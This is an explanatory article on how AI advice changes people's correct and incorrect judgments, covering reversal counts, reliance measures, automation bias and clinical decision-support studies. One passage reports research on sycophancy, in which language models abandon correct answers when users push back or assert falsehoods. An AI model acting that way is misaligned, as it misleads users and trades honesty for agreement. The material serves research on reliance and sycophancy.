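# AI advice that talks people out of correct beliefs

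## What it means to be talked out of a correct belief

People who ask an AI system for advice often have an answer in mind. If that answer is right and the system's is wrong, asking can leave them worse off. Psychologists, aviation researchers and physicians have studied this kind of loss for decades, first with cockpit warnings and diagnostic software and lately with chatbots. The same systems also correct people who start out wrong, so the number of people talked out of correct answers means little without the number corrected.

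Suppose someone correctly believes that Rome (at nearly 42 degrees north) is further north than New York (a little under 41). The belief is easy to doubt, because Rome has milder winters and people remember maps badly. Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, traced some of these errors to a habit of lining places up with one another. The person asks a chatbot which city is further north. It answers "New York" and mentions snow, and the person switches to that answer.

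The *initial judgment* is the answer the person held before asking the chatbot, the *advice* is the chatbot's answer, and the *final judgment* is the answer the person ends with.

### The eight combinations

Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, list them all. In plain terms they are:

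| Initial judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Preserved correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful reversal |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement on the right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer dropped despite support |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Error confirmed, or swapped for another error |
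| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Recovery despite wrong advice |

The person in the Rome example made a harmful reversal. Holding firm would have counted as a preserved correct answer. If someone had started with New York and the chatbot had said "Rome", switching would have been a helpful reversal, and staying with New York would have been a missed correction.

On a question with two possible answers, these four outcomes cover every case in which the person and the AI disagree. Those cases also reveal the most about influence. If the person already thinks "Rome" and the chatbot answers "Rome", a final answer of "Rome" could come from either, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats such cases as no evidence of reliance. On questions with more than two options, the four outcomes don't cover every disagreement, because the person and the AI can give different wrong answers.

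The literature has no settled name for the harmful reversal. Older clinical papers call it an accepted "negative consultation". Most papers on AI advice count it as *overreliance*, which means following AI advice when the advice is wrong, but that term covers more than one row of the table. If a person wrongly thinks the answer is New York, the chatbot says the same and the person keeps that answer, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this broad definition, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reserves "over-reliance" for people who were right at first and then switched. One scheme in the review labels the helpful reversal "beneficial over-reliance". Two experiments can therefore report the same overreliance figure even though the advice talked quite different shares of people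 out of correct beliefs.

### Events that look similar

Someone who has no idea which city is further north, asks a chatbot, and comes away believing it is New York has picked up a false belief without losing a true one. This may well be more common in daily life than being talked out of a correct belief. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know. The distinction matters for remedies because a design that encourages people to stand by their own judgment does little for someone who has no view to weigh against the advice.

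A person can also start with a false belief and leave the conversation more sure of it. This can happen when the AI simply agrees, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a less obvious way. A language model may include the correct fact in its reply but add so much affirmation, or put the fact so indirectly, that the user keeps the false belief. In the study's test with paid online participants, some replies that did push back still came across as neutral or affirming. A researcher who labels only the text of the replies would count these as corrections.

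A user can also talk an AI out of a correct answer. Researchers call the general tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*, and they measure it much as they measure harmful reversals in people. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) first collects a model's answers without pressure, keeps only the questions the model answered correctly, and then adds pressure to see which answers change. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models turned initially correct judgments into incorrect ones at rates of 13% to 27.5% when users asserted something false.

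Such figures can mislead on their own. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted changes in both directions. When it had room for a long reply, one of them, Qwen3-4B, gave up 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Studies of people also need to count both kinds of change, because a person who never reverses is safe from bad advice but gets no benefit from good advice.

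### The judge and the advisor

To detect a harmful reversal, a researcher has to know what the person thought before getting the advice. The standard design for this comes from research on advice between people. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced an arrangement in which a judge is responsible for the decision and an advisor only offers an opinion. In the form that became common, the judge answers, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. The question may have fixed options or call for a number, such as the distance between two cities. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, found 143 studies of advice-based decisions from 2006 to 2020.

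Studying AI advice with this design requires little more than replacing the advisor with an AI system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. Raees and Papangelis found an answer given before the advice in 20 of their 22 experiments. Experiments that show the advice together with the question can measure accuracy and agreement, but not whether anyone changed their answer.

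*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the first answer also lets researchers compare the final decisions with what the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two would have achieved.

The design also has drawbacks. A person who has just typed an answer may feel more committed to it than someone who has only thought about the question, so experiments could understate how easily advice changes people's minds elsewhere. People also change some answers on a second look without any advice, so a study needs a comparison group or a baseline to account for this. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 tested laypeople, often on tasks unrelated to their work.

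Before chatbots, research in this tradition mostly found that people were stubborn. In *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004), people gave their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, and more knowledgeable people discounted advice more heavily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found much the same with AI. The AI was correct 77% of the time across the datasets, yet when its correct advice contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted it in only 34% of cases. Missed corrections were a serious problem there, and reducing harmful reversals by making people more stubborn would make that problem worse.

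### Automation bias

Another line of research, on people who trust machines too much, began in cockpits. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which the automated alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

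Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term *automation bias* for errors of this sort, which arise when people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite other evidence against it.

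*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

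The students underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it gave correct directions 94% of the time. Yet they followed it even when it contradicted instruments that they knew to be perfect. Although the aid caused new errors, the students who had it did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others.

Automation bias and the harmful reversal overlap but are not the same. A student who never looked at the gauges made a commission error, but had no correct judgment to lose. Conversely, a person may read an AI's argument carefully, find it convincing and give up a correct answer, which is hardly a failure to check. However, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes automation bias as causing clinicians to reverse their own correct decisions after wrong computer advice.

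The second possibility, that a bad argument persuades a careful reader, became more important with language models. A language model is a program trained on large collections of text to predict the next word, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. A label such as "fire" or a score such as 0.8 gives a person only a verdict to accept or reject. A language model also produces reasons and replies to objections, in fluent text that sounds equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong.

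*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. Some related evidence comes from outside medicine, where Jones and colleagues compared conversations with a language model to a bare hint of the form "The correct answer is: A". The conversations moved people's confidence about 20 points further towards the advisor's answer than the hint did.

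### Beliefs and lucky guesses

So far a "correct initial judgment" has meant a correct answer, which is all that many experiments record, but a correct answer can be a guess. Suppose 100 people who have no idea about the latitudes of Rome and New York have to say which city is farther north. About 50 will correctly pick Rome. If an AI then tells everyone "New York" and they all accept it, the experiment will record about 50 harmful reversals, although nobody knew the answer. It is also sensible for someone who is guessing to defer to a source that is usually right.

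In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Wrong answers that experimenters assign this way are *planted errors*, as distinct from mistakes an AI makes unprompted. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's answer. Among students who had been right on that question, 96% switched to the false answer if the model had been accurate in the four earlier conversations, and 71% switched if it had been right half the time.

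Those rates are startling, but each is based on fewer than 25 people. They also come from the questions on which the students were least sure, with an average confidence of 21%. To allow for this, the researchers used a baseline for switching by chance of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea, and at 21% confidence it is about 40%. The students switched far more often than that, but they had barely believed many of the answers they gave up.

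Low confidence does not explain the whole effect. In a later experiment, the researchers chose questions that students had answered with high confidence, and the model still moved confidence by 39 points when it argued against a correct answer. Losing a lucky guess can also do harm, because students may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

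Recording confidence therefore helps to separate beliefs from guesses, but only to the extent that confidence tracks accuracy. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the answers they give with 90% confidence are correct, and the same test applies to an AI system that attaches percentages to its answers. (Some papers also use "calibrating" to an AI to mean trusting it about as much as its accuracy warrants.) When Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 other students, average confidence was 64% and average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than coin flips. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the gap between confidence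 and accuracy is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

A confident, correct answer may rest on a poor reason. Someone may place Rome further north than New York only because Europe as a whole seems to sit higher on the map, and have little to say when a chatbot brings up New York's snow. If a study records only answers, its count of harmful reversals is best read as an upper limit on the number of correct beliefs that people abandoned. Such a study will also miss people who stick with Rome but no longer quite believe it.

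## How the damage is counted, and how much of it is reasonable

Suppose a person answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 70% right before seeing any advice. An AI gets 90% right, and its errors are independent of the person's, so it does no worse on the questions that the person gets wrong. The answers then fall into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 630 | 70 |
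| Person wrong at first | 270 | 30 |

When a question has two options, a person and an AI who are both wrong have chosen the same answer, so they disagree only when one of them is right. This happens in 340 cases. The person is right in 70 of them and the AI is right in the other 270. If the person switches to the AI's answer in half of each group, the advice causes 35 harmful reversals and 135 helpful ones, and the number of right answers rises from 700 to 800.

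### One count, many rates

A researcher could report those 35 harmful reversals in any of these ways:

| 35 harmful reversals as a share of | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Answers that were right at first | 700 | 5% |
| Disagreements between person and AI | 340 | 10.3% |
| Cases of wrong advice | 100 | 35% |
| Right answers that met wrong advice | 70 | 50% |

The broad definition of overreliance also counts the 30 cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. This brings the total to 65 wrong final answers after 100 pieces of wrong advice.

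Published rates differ in this way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, reports 38 harmful reversals in 560 assisted judgments, or about 7% of all judgments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, report that AI misled quiz teams on 1.7% of the answers that the teams had right at first. To compare the two rates, a reader would have to know how often people with a right answer received wrong advice in each experiment.

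Harmful reversals as a share of all judgments are the better measure of how much harm a system does in use, because that share depends on how often the AI is wrong. To learn how people behave when they are right and the AI is wrong, it is better to count reversals as a share of those cases alone. If the AI in the example improved from 90% to 95% accuracy and the person's habits stayed the same, harmful reversals would fall from 3.5% to 1.75% of all judgments but would still occur in 50% of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

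### RSR and RAIR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the right answers that met wrong advice:

RSR = (right at first, AI wrong, right at the end) / (right at first, AI wrong)

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the wrong answers that met right advice:

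RAIR = (wrong at first, AI right, right at the end) / (wrong at first, AI right)

RSR and RAIR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the example, RSR is 35/70 and RAIR is 135/270, so both are 0.5. On two-option questions, 1 − RSR is the share of right answers that people gave up when the AI's advice was wrong, and 1 − RAIR is the share of wrong answers that they kept when the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in ten of their 22 experiments and RSR in nine, while 16 reported plain accuracy.

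Neither number means much without the other. A person who never switches has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and a person who always switches has an RSR of 0 and a RAIR of 1. Someone who switches in 30% of disagreements, with no idea which advice is right, will have a RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7. The two add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong, however often they switch. A sum clearly above 1 suggests that the person can tell the difference, an ability called *discrimination*.

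This check changes how some published results look. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. In the group that saw the verdict without an explanation, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants kept their own answer in 72% of cases when the advice was wrong and 70% when it was right, so they were ignoring most advice, right or wrong.

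A combined score can also rise when people are no better at spotting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) combined following right advice and overriding wrong advice into one score, and adding explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In the 1,000-question example, a person who starts switching to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 50% gains 27 correct answers and loses 7, which raises their accuracy by two percentage points with no improvement in spotting errors.

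Some researchers use odds instead of shares. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a measure from Cabitza and colleagues that divides the odds of a harmful reversal by the odds of a preserved correct answer, both calculated over all cases. The result is 1 in the example, because the person gave up 35 correct answers after wrong advice and kept 35. A result above 1 means people gave up more of these answers than they kept. A matching ratio compares missed corrections with helpful reversals when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right.

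### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people rarely swap one answer for another. They move their estimate some of the way, and researchers measure the move as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that Rome is 6,000 km from New York, hears 8,000 km from a chatbot and settles on 7,000 km. The person has moved 1,000 km out of a possible 2,000, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means full adoption. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, so readers who want to compute it should not copy it from there.)

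The measure captures influence but not harm. The true distance is about 6,900 km. The person began at 6,000 km, got advice of 8,000 km, and ended at 7,000 km, only 100 km off, because the first estimate was too low and the advice was too high. Someone who began at 7,000 km and gave the same advice the same weight would have ended at 7,500 km, and their error would have grown from 100 km to 600 km. To find harm, a researcher has to compare each estimate with the truth or classify answers as right or wrong.

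According to earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, while moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. Moving halfway suits two sources of similar accuracy, and a much better advisor deserves more weight. The average can also mislead, since it could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way or that three in ten people adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it.

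The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice, and if the two are very close, a small change in the estimate produces a huge weight. People also sometimes move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight, or past it, which gives a weight above 1. Many researchers change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

Others keep the weight within that range by dividing the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This version ignores the direction of the move. If the person who began at 6,000 km reacted to the advice of 8,000 by dropping to 5,000, the ordinary weight would be −0.5. The bounded version gives 0.25, the same as if the person had moved a quarter of the way toward the chatbot's answer.

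### How often the AI is right when it disagrees

Judging how many of the 35 harmful reversals were unreasonable requires knowing what a sensible person would have done. That person would need to know how likely the AI is to be right when it disagrees with them, which is different from its overall accuracy.

Call the AI's accuracy *a* and the person's *h*. On a two-option question, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the person wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the person is right and the AI wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*). The chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is therefore

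*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.7, this is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. A person who knows these two figures and nothing else about the question should switch every time. They would end with 900 right answers instead of 700, but would lose 70 that were originally right. A more cautious person who switched half the time would make only 35 harmful reversals but miss 135 corrections, and would end with 100 fewer right answers than the person who always switched.

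The difference between the two probabilities in the formula is *a* − *h*, so switching improves accuracy on average whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. This holds even if their errors are not independent. If the AI in the example failed only on questions that the person also got wrong, switching in every disagreement would lose no right answers and gain 200. If it failed only where the person was right, switching would lose 100 and gain 300. The net gain is 200 either way, and the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement ranges from 100% in the first case to 75% in the second.

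When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can both be wrong but choose different answers. If that happened in all 30 cases in the example where both were wrong, the AI would be right in 270 of the 370 disagreements, or 73%, and the person in 19%, so switching to the AI's answer would still be the better choice.

The person's accuracy also varies from question to question, so *h* should be the chance of being right on the question at hand. A person should keep their answer only when that chance is higher than the AI's accuracy. Against an AI that is right 90% of the time, they need to be more than 90% sure, and that confidence must be well founded. Someone who is right 95% of the time when feeling this sure should keep their answer, because the AI is then right in only 32% of disagreements. But confidence may be misplaced. On the tricky questions that Jones and colleagues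 chose, people were right on only 55% of their most confident answers, and the same AI would be right in 88% of disagreements with someone who had that record.

As AI systems improve, switching to their answers becomes more reasonable and does less harm. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the person in the example could lose only 7 right answers by switching and could gain 297.

### What planted errors change

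If the AI is right only half the time, the person is right and the AI wrong in 350 cases, and the reverse is true in 150. The chance that the AI is right when they disagree drops from 79% to 30%. Someone who still switches half the time makes 175 harmful reversals and 75 helpful ones, and their accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

| AI's accuracy | AI right when it disagrees | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals | Final accuracy |
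|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 35 | 135 | 80% |
| 50% | 30% | 175 | 75 | 60% |

The person's behaviour is the same in both rows, and so are RSR and RAIR, at 0.5. Only the AI's error rate differs, and this is enough to turn useful advice into harmful advice. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore show how people react to wrong answers, but its overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether a real system helps.

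Many experiments show participants far more AI errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues trained an AI that classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, then chose the reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did the same with a similar model that was also 86% accurate, and did not tell participants its accuracy. People judge these reviews correctly about 55% of the time. By the formula, when a person and the AI disagree, an AI that is 86% accurate would be right about 83% of the time, and one that is 50% accurate would be right about 45% of the time. A participant who assumed roughly the AI's true accuracy and followed its advice would therefore have done badly in the experiment, even though the same approach would have worked well outside it.

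The researchers had a good reason for doing this. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time, the person is right and the AI wrong on only 7 questions in 100. A participant who answers 24 questions would face fewer than two such cases on average, too few to learn anything about that person. When the AI is wrong half the time, the average is more than eight. But people may learn during the session that the advice is poor and start to discount it, so RSR may be higher in such an experiment than with an AI that people have good reason to trust. In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a working AI.

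### Deferring to a more reliable source

The arithmetic favours switching, but philosophers disagree about whether a person should simply take the word of a more reliable source. On one view, often called *preemption*, the source's answer should replace the person's own reasons. On the *total evidence* view, the person should weigh the source's answer alongside their own reasons, as further and perhaps very strong evidence.

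The argument for preemption is that people who choose which advice to follow usually do worse than people who always defer. In the example, full deference yields 900 right answers. A person who sometimes refuses the AI's advice beats that only by saving more right answers than they lose in missed corrections. Since there are 270 corrections to miss and only 70 right answers to save, the person must refuse wrong advice at almost four times the rate of right advice (270/70 is about 3.9). The participants in the hotel-review experiment refused the two at nearly the same rate. People tend to feel that they can tell when advice is wrong, but they are relying on the same judgment that the source has already outperformed.

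Defenders of total evidence reply that reliability is an average. A chatbot may be right 90% of the time overall but much less often on questions that require, for example, reading a map. Someone who looked at an atlas this morning has a reason to believe that Rome is further north than New York, and the chatbot's record on other questions does not cancel that reason. A person who defers completely also cannot notice when the source gets worse. And people who all defer to the same source make the same mistakes, so they cannot catch errors by comparing answers.

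Each side can accept much of the other's view, since preemption makes most sense when a person has no special information about the question, and total evidence when the person does. Schemmer and colleagues draw a similar line between kinds of error. If an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people perform best by always following whichever is better on average, the AI or their own judgment. If the errors follow a pattern, people may learn to recognise them and should judge case by case.

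He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, mention two standards for when to rely on an AI: when it is more accurate than people or, ideally, only when it is right. A person can try to meet the first standard with the information available at the time. The second means an RSR and a RAIR of 1, which a person could reach reliably only by already knowing the answers. By the first standard, many harmful reversals are reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

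Schemmer and colleagues set a standard between these, calling reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The person in the example who always switches gets 900 right, the same as the AI, and so fails this test, even though always switching is the best strategy for someone with no further information.

The calculation assumes that losing a right answer is as bad as missing a correction. In the example, switching stops being worthwhile only if losing a right answer is nearly four times as bad. It can be that much worse when the stakes differ. In medicine, the patients harmed by a reversal are also different from those helped by a correction. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters a great deal ethically whether an AI convinced someone of a wrong answer or the person would have got it wrong anyway.

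### Other faults to look for

An inflated error rate is easy to spot in a paper's methods section. Some other faults are harder to see in the results.

Casolin and colleagues think the main problem with the traditional way of measuring reliance is that it doesn't record people's initial judgments. Liu (2026) gives an example in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, from an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI's help. When the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but accuracy before the advice had varied almost as much. On average, participants were right 47.3% of the time before the wrong advice and 45.7% after it. Complicated tasks seemed to make people easier to mislead when only final answers were counted, but the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu took the initial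 answers into account.

When the advice appears with the question, participants give no first answer without it. Researchers can partly make up for this by adding a second group that works without the AI. If that group gets 70% right and the assisted group gets 80%, the advice has probably helped. But comparing the groups shows only the net effect. Over 1,000 answers, the ten-point gain could come from 135 helpful reversals and 35 harmful ones, or from 100 helpful reversals and no harmful ones.

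Without a control group, the count can also include people who would have changed their answers without the advice. On a two-option question, anyone who spontaneously drops the right answer switches to the AI's wrong one, so the change looks like persuasion. Suppose a control group answered twice without advice and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. Then 7 of the 70 threatened answers in the example would have been lost anyway, and the advice would account for 28 of the 35 harmful reversals.

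The longer the gap between someone's two answers, the greater the risk of mistaking ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the AI. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged each image without the AI and then with it at least two weeks later, and no group judged the images twice without it. Some of their reversals, both harmful and helpful, might therefore have happened without the AI.

### The stress-test reanalysis

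Liu's trip-planning result comes from a reanalysis of public data from five experiments with 1,074 participants, which Liu uses to develop a "stress test." For the cases in which the AI was wrong, Liu compared people's accuracy before and after the advice. In an art task and a dermatology task, participants made 24 judgments each, and the AI misled them on five.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
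| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Mean RSR | .666 | .851 |
| Mean RAIR | .306 | .100 |

For every 100 judgments where the AI's advice was wrong, the art participants ended up with about 17 fewer right answers and the dermatology participants with about 7 fewer. The dermatology participants were professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field, but their smaller loss may reflect a general reluctance to take the AI's advice rather than their expertise. Their RAIR figures show that when the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its correction only a tenth of the time.

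Adding RSR and RAIR gives 0.97 for art and 0.95 for dermatology. Both sums are below 1, which means people in both groups stuck to their own answers slightly more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The dermatology group kept more right answers because they kept more answers of every kind. This doesn't prove that nobody could tell right advice from wrong, because the cases the AI got wrong may have been unusually hard, and people who are unsure switch more readily. Participants were right 51% of the time before the advice, about what guessing would give on a two-option question, so some of the right answers they lost were probably lucky guesses. Each participant also saw only five wrong answers from the AI, and had been right at first on two or three of those cases, so individual RSR scores are very rough.

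In the art data, participants who ended with more right answers on the five misleading cases tended to score lower on the 19 cases with correct advice (a correlation of −.42). The link was stronger for the change in accuracy after misleading advice, with people who lost less accuracy tending to do worse when the advice was correct (−.61). The pattern was weaker in dermatology. Liu concludes that a test of how well people resist wrong advice should also report how much they gain from correct advice, since an interface could otherwise pass by making people distrust the AI.

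In another of the five experiments, 100 people chose chess moves over 30 rounds. For some of them, the AI's advice dropped from 80% good to 20% good after round 20. These players chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten rounds before the drop, 21% in the next five, close to the AI's own rate, and 33% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no matching decline, so the damage came from the advice. This supports the objection to complete deference, because players who had benefited from following the AI for 20 rounds were slow to stop when its advice got worse.

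He and colleagues gave some participants a tutorial on logical reasoning questions. The tutorial improved their estimates of how well they were doing, but Liu found in the same data that they did about as well as before when the AI was wrong.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

If people could reliably take the AI's right answers and refuse its wrong ones, the person in the example would end with 970 right answers out of 1,000, more than the person or the AI could get alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at how often people and AI together do better than either alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations,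 a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). In the worked example, too, the person improves from 70% to 80% with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 90%.

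The average conceals a sharp split. Where the AI was better than people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
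| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it are not. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Someone who switches indiscriminately always ends up between their own accuracy and the AI's, because each answer in effect comes from one or the other at random. The 69% on hotel reviews is within that range, but the 90% on birds is outside it. People could have reached 90% only by telling good advice from bad, or by using the AI's input to work out answers they would otherwise have missed.

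When the AI is more accurate than the person, harmful reversals do not explain why the person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone. The person in the example missed 135 corrections and kept 35 right answers that the AI got wrong, and so finished 100 answers behind the AI. Someone who made all 70 possible harmful reversals but accepted every correction would have matched the AI. Harmful reversals explain part of the gap only when the person is compared with people who can tell good advice from bad.

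This analysis is limited because its results varied enormously between experiments, and the experiments researchers chose to run may not resemble how people use AI at work. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On open-ended tasks, such as producing a text or an image, people and AI together beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.19 standard deviations, although that gain could be chance. The search for studies ended in June 2023, too early to include most experiments with chatbots. Where the law or a professional duty requires a person to decide, AI can't be used alone, so the gain over people alone is the more useful figure.

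People and AI can also combine their answers without either advising the other, so nobody has to decide whether to defer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and machines made of over 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors that tended to cancel out. But pooling works only while people's errors differ from the AI's, and people who see the AI's answer first and adopt it add nothing.

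## Wrong AI advice in medicine

Doctors took advice from computers long before language models existed. Programs suggested diagnoses, interpreted electrocardiograms and checked prescriptions, and a few studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after the program gave its own. Papers on AI in medicine still quote two numbers from that period, a 6% to 11% rate of harmful reversals and a 26% rise in wrong decisions, and both are easy to misread.

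### The 6% to 11% range

The range comes from a systematic review that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes the four studies behind it. In a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, consulting a diagnostic program removed the correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and added it in 12%. In 2003, Berner and colleagues found 21 harmful reversals in 272 cases, about 8%. Westbrook and colleagues reported 7% in 2005, and McKibbon and Fridsma reported 11% in 2006. In the last two studies, the clinicians looked things up in electronic reference sources, which is closer to searching the web than to receiving a machine's recommendation.

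All four rates are shares of all cases, so they understate how often clinicians gave up an answer that was right. In the Westbrook study, clinicians got 29% of answers right before using the system and 50% after, while 7% of answers went from right to wrong. The clinicians therefore gave up 7 of every 29 right answers, or about a quarter. To reach 50%, they must also have corrected about 28 of every 71 wrong answers, so the system did much more good than harm overall.

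PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work in patient safety, describes the range as how often clinicians "overrode their own correct decisions in favor of erroneous advice". The rates in the four studies don't show how often clinicians with a right answer received bad advice, so they can't support the conclusion a reader could easily draw, that clinicians who were right resisted bad advice about nine times in ten. Goddard points out that few studies in the field stated how reliable the system was. The four studies also didn't control for answers that clinicians would have changed anyway, so Goddard left these studies out of the pooled analysis that produced the second number.

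### Where the 26% comes from

PSQH's article credits the 26% to a 2014 paper by Goddard and colleagues, and *Stuck on Suggestions* credits it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. The calculation is already in the 2012 thesis. It pools four experiments that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who did not:

| | Wrong decisions | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the wrong output | 231 | 427 | 54% |
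| Without it | 172 | 407 | 42% |

After weighting the experiments, Goddard found that wrong output made a wrong decision 1.26 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a relative increase of 26%. The error rate itself rose by about 12 percentage points.

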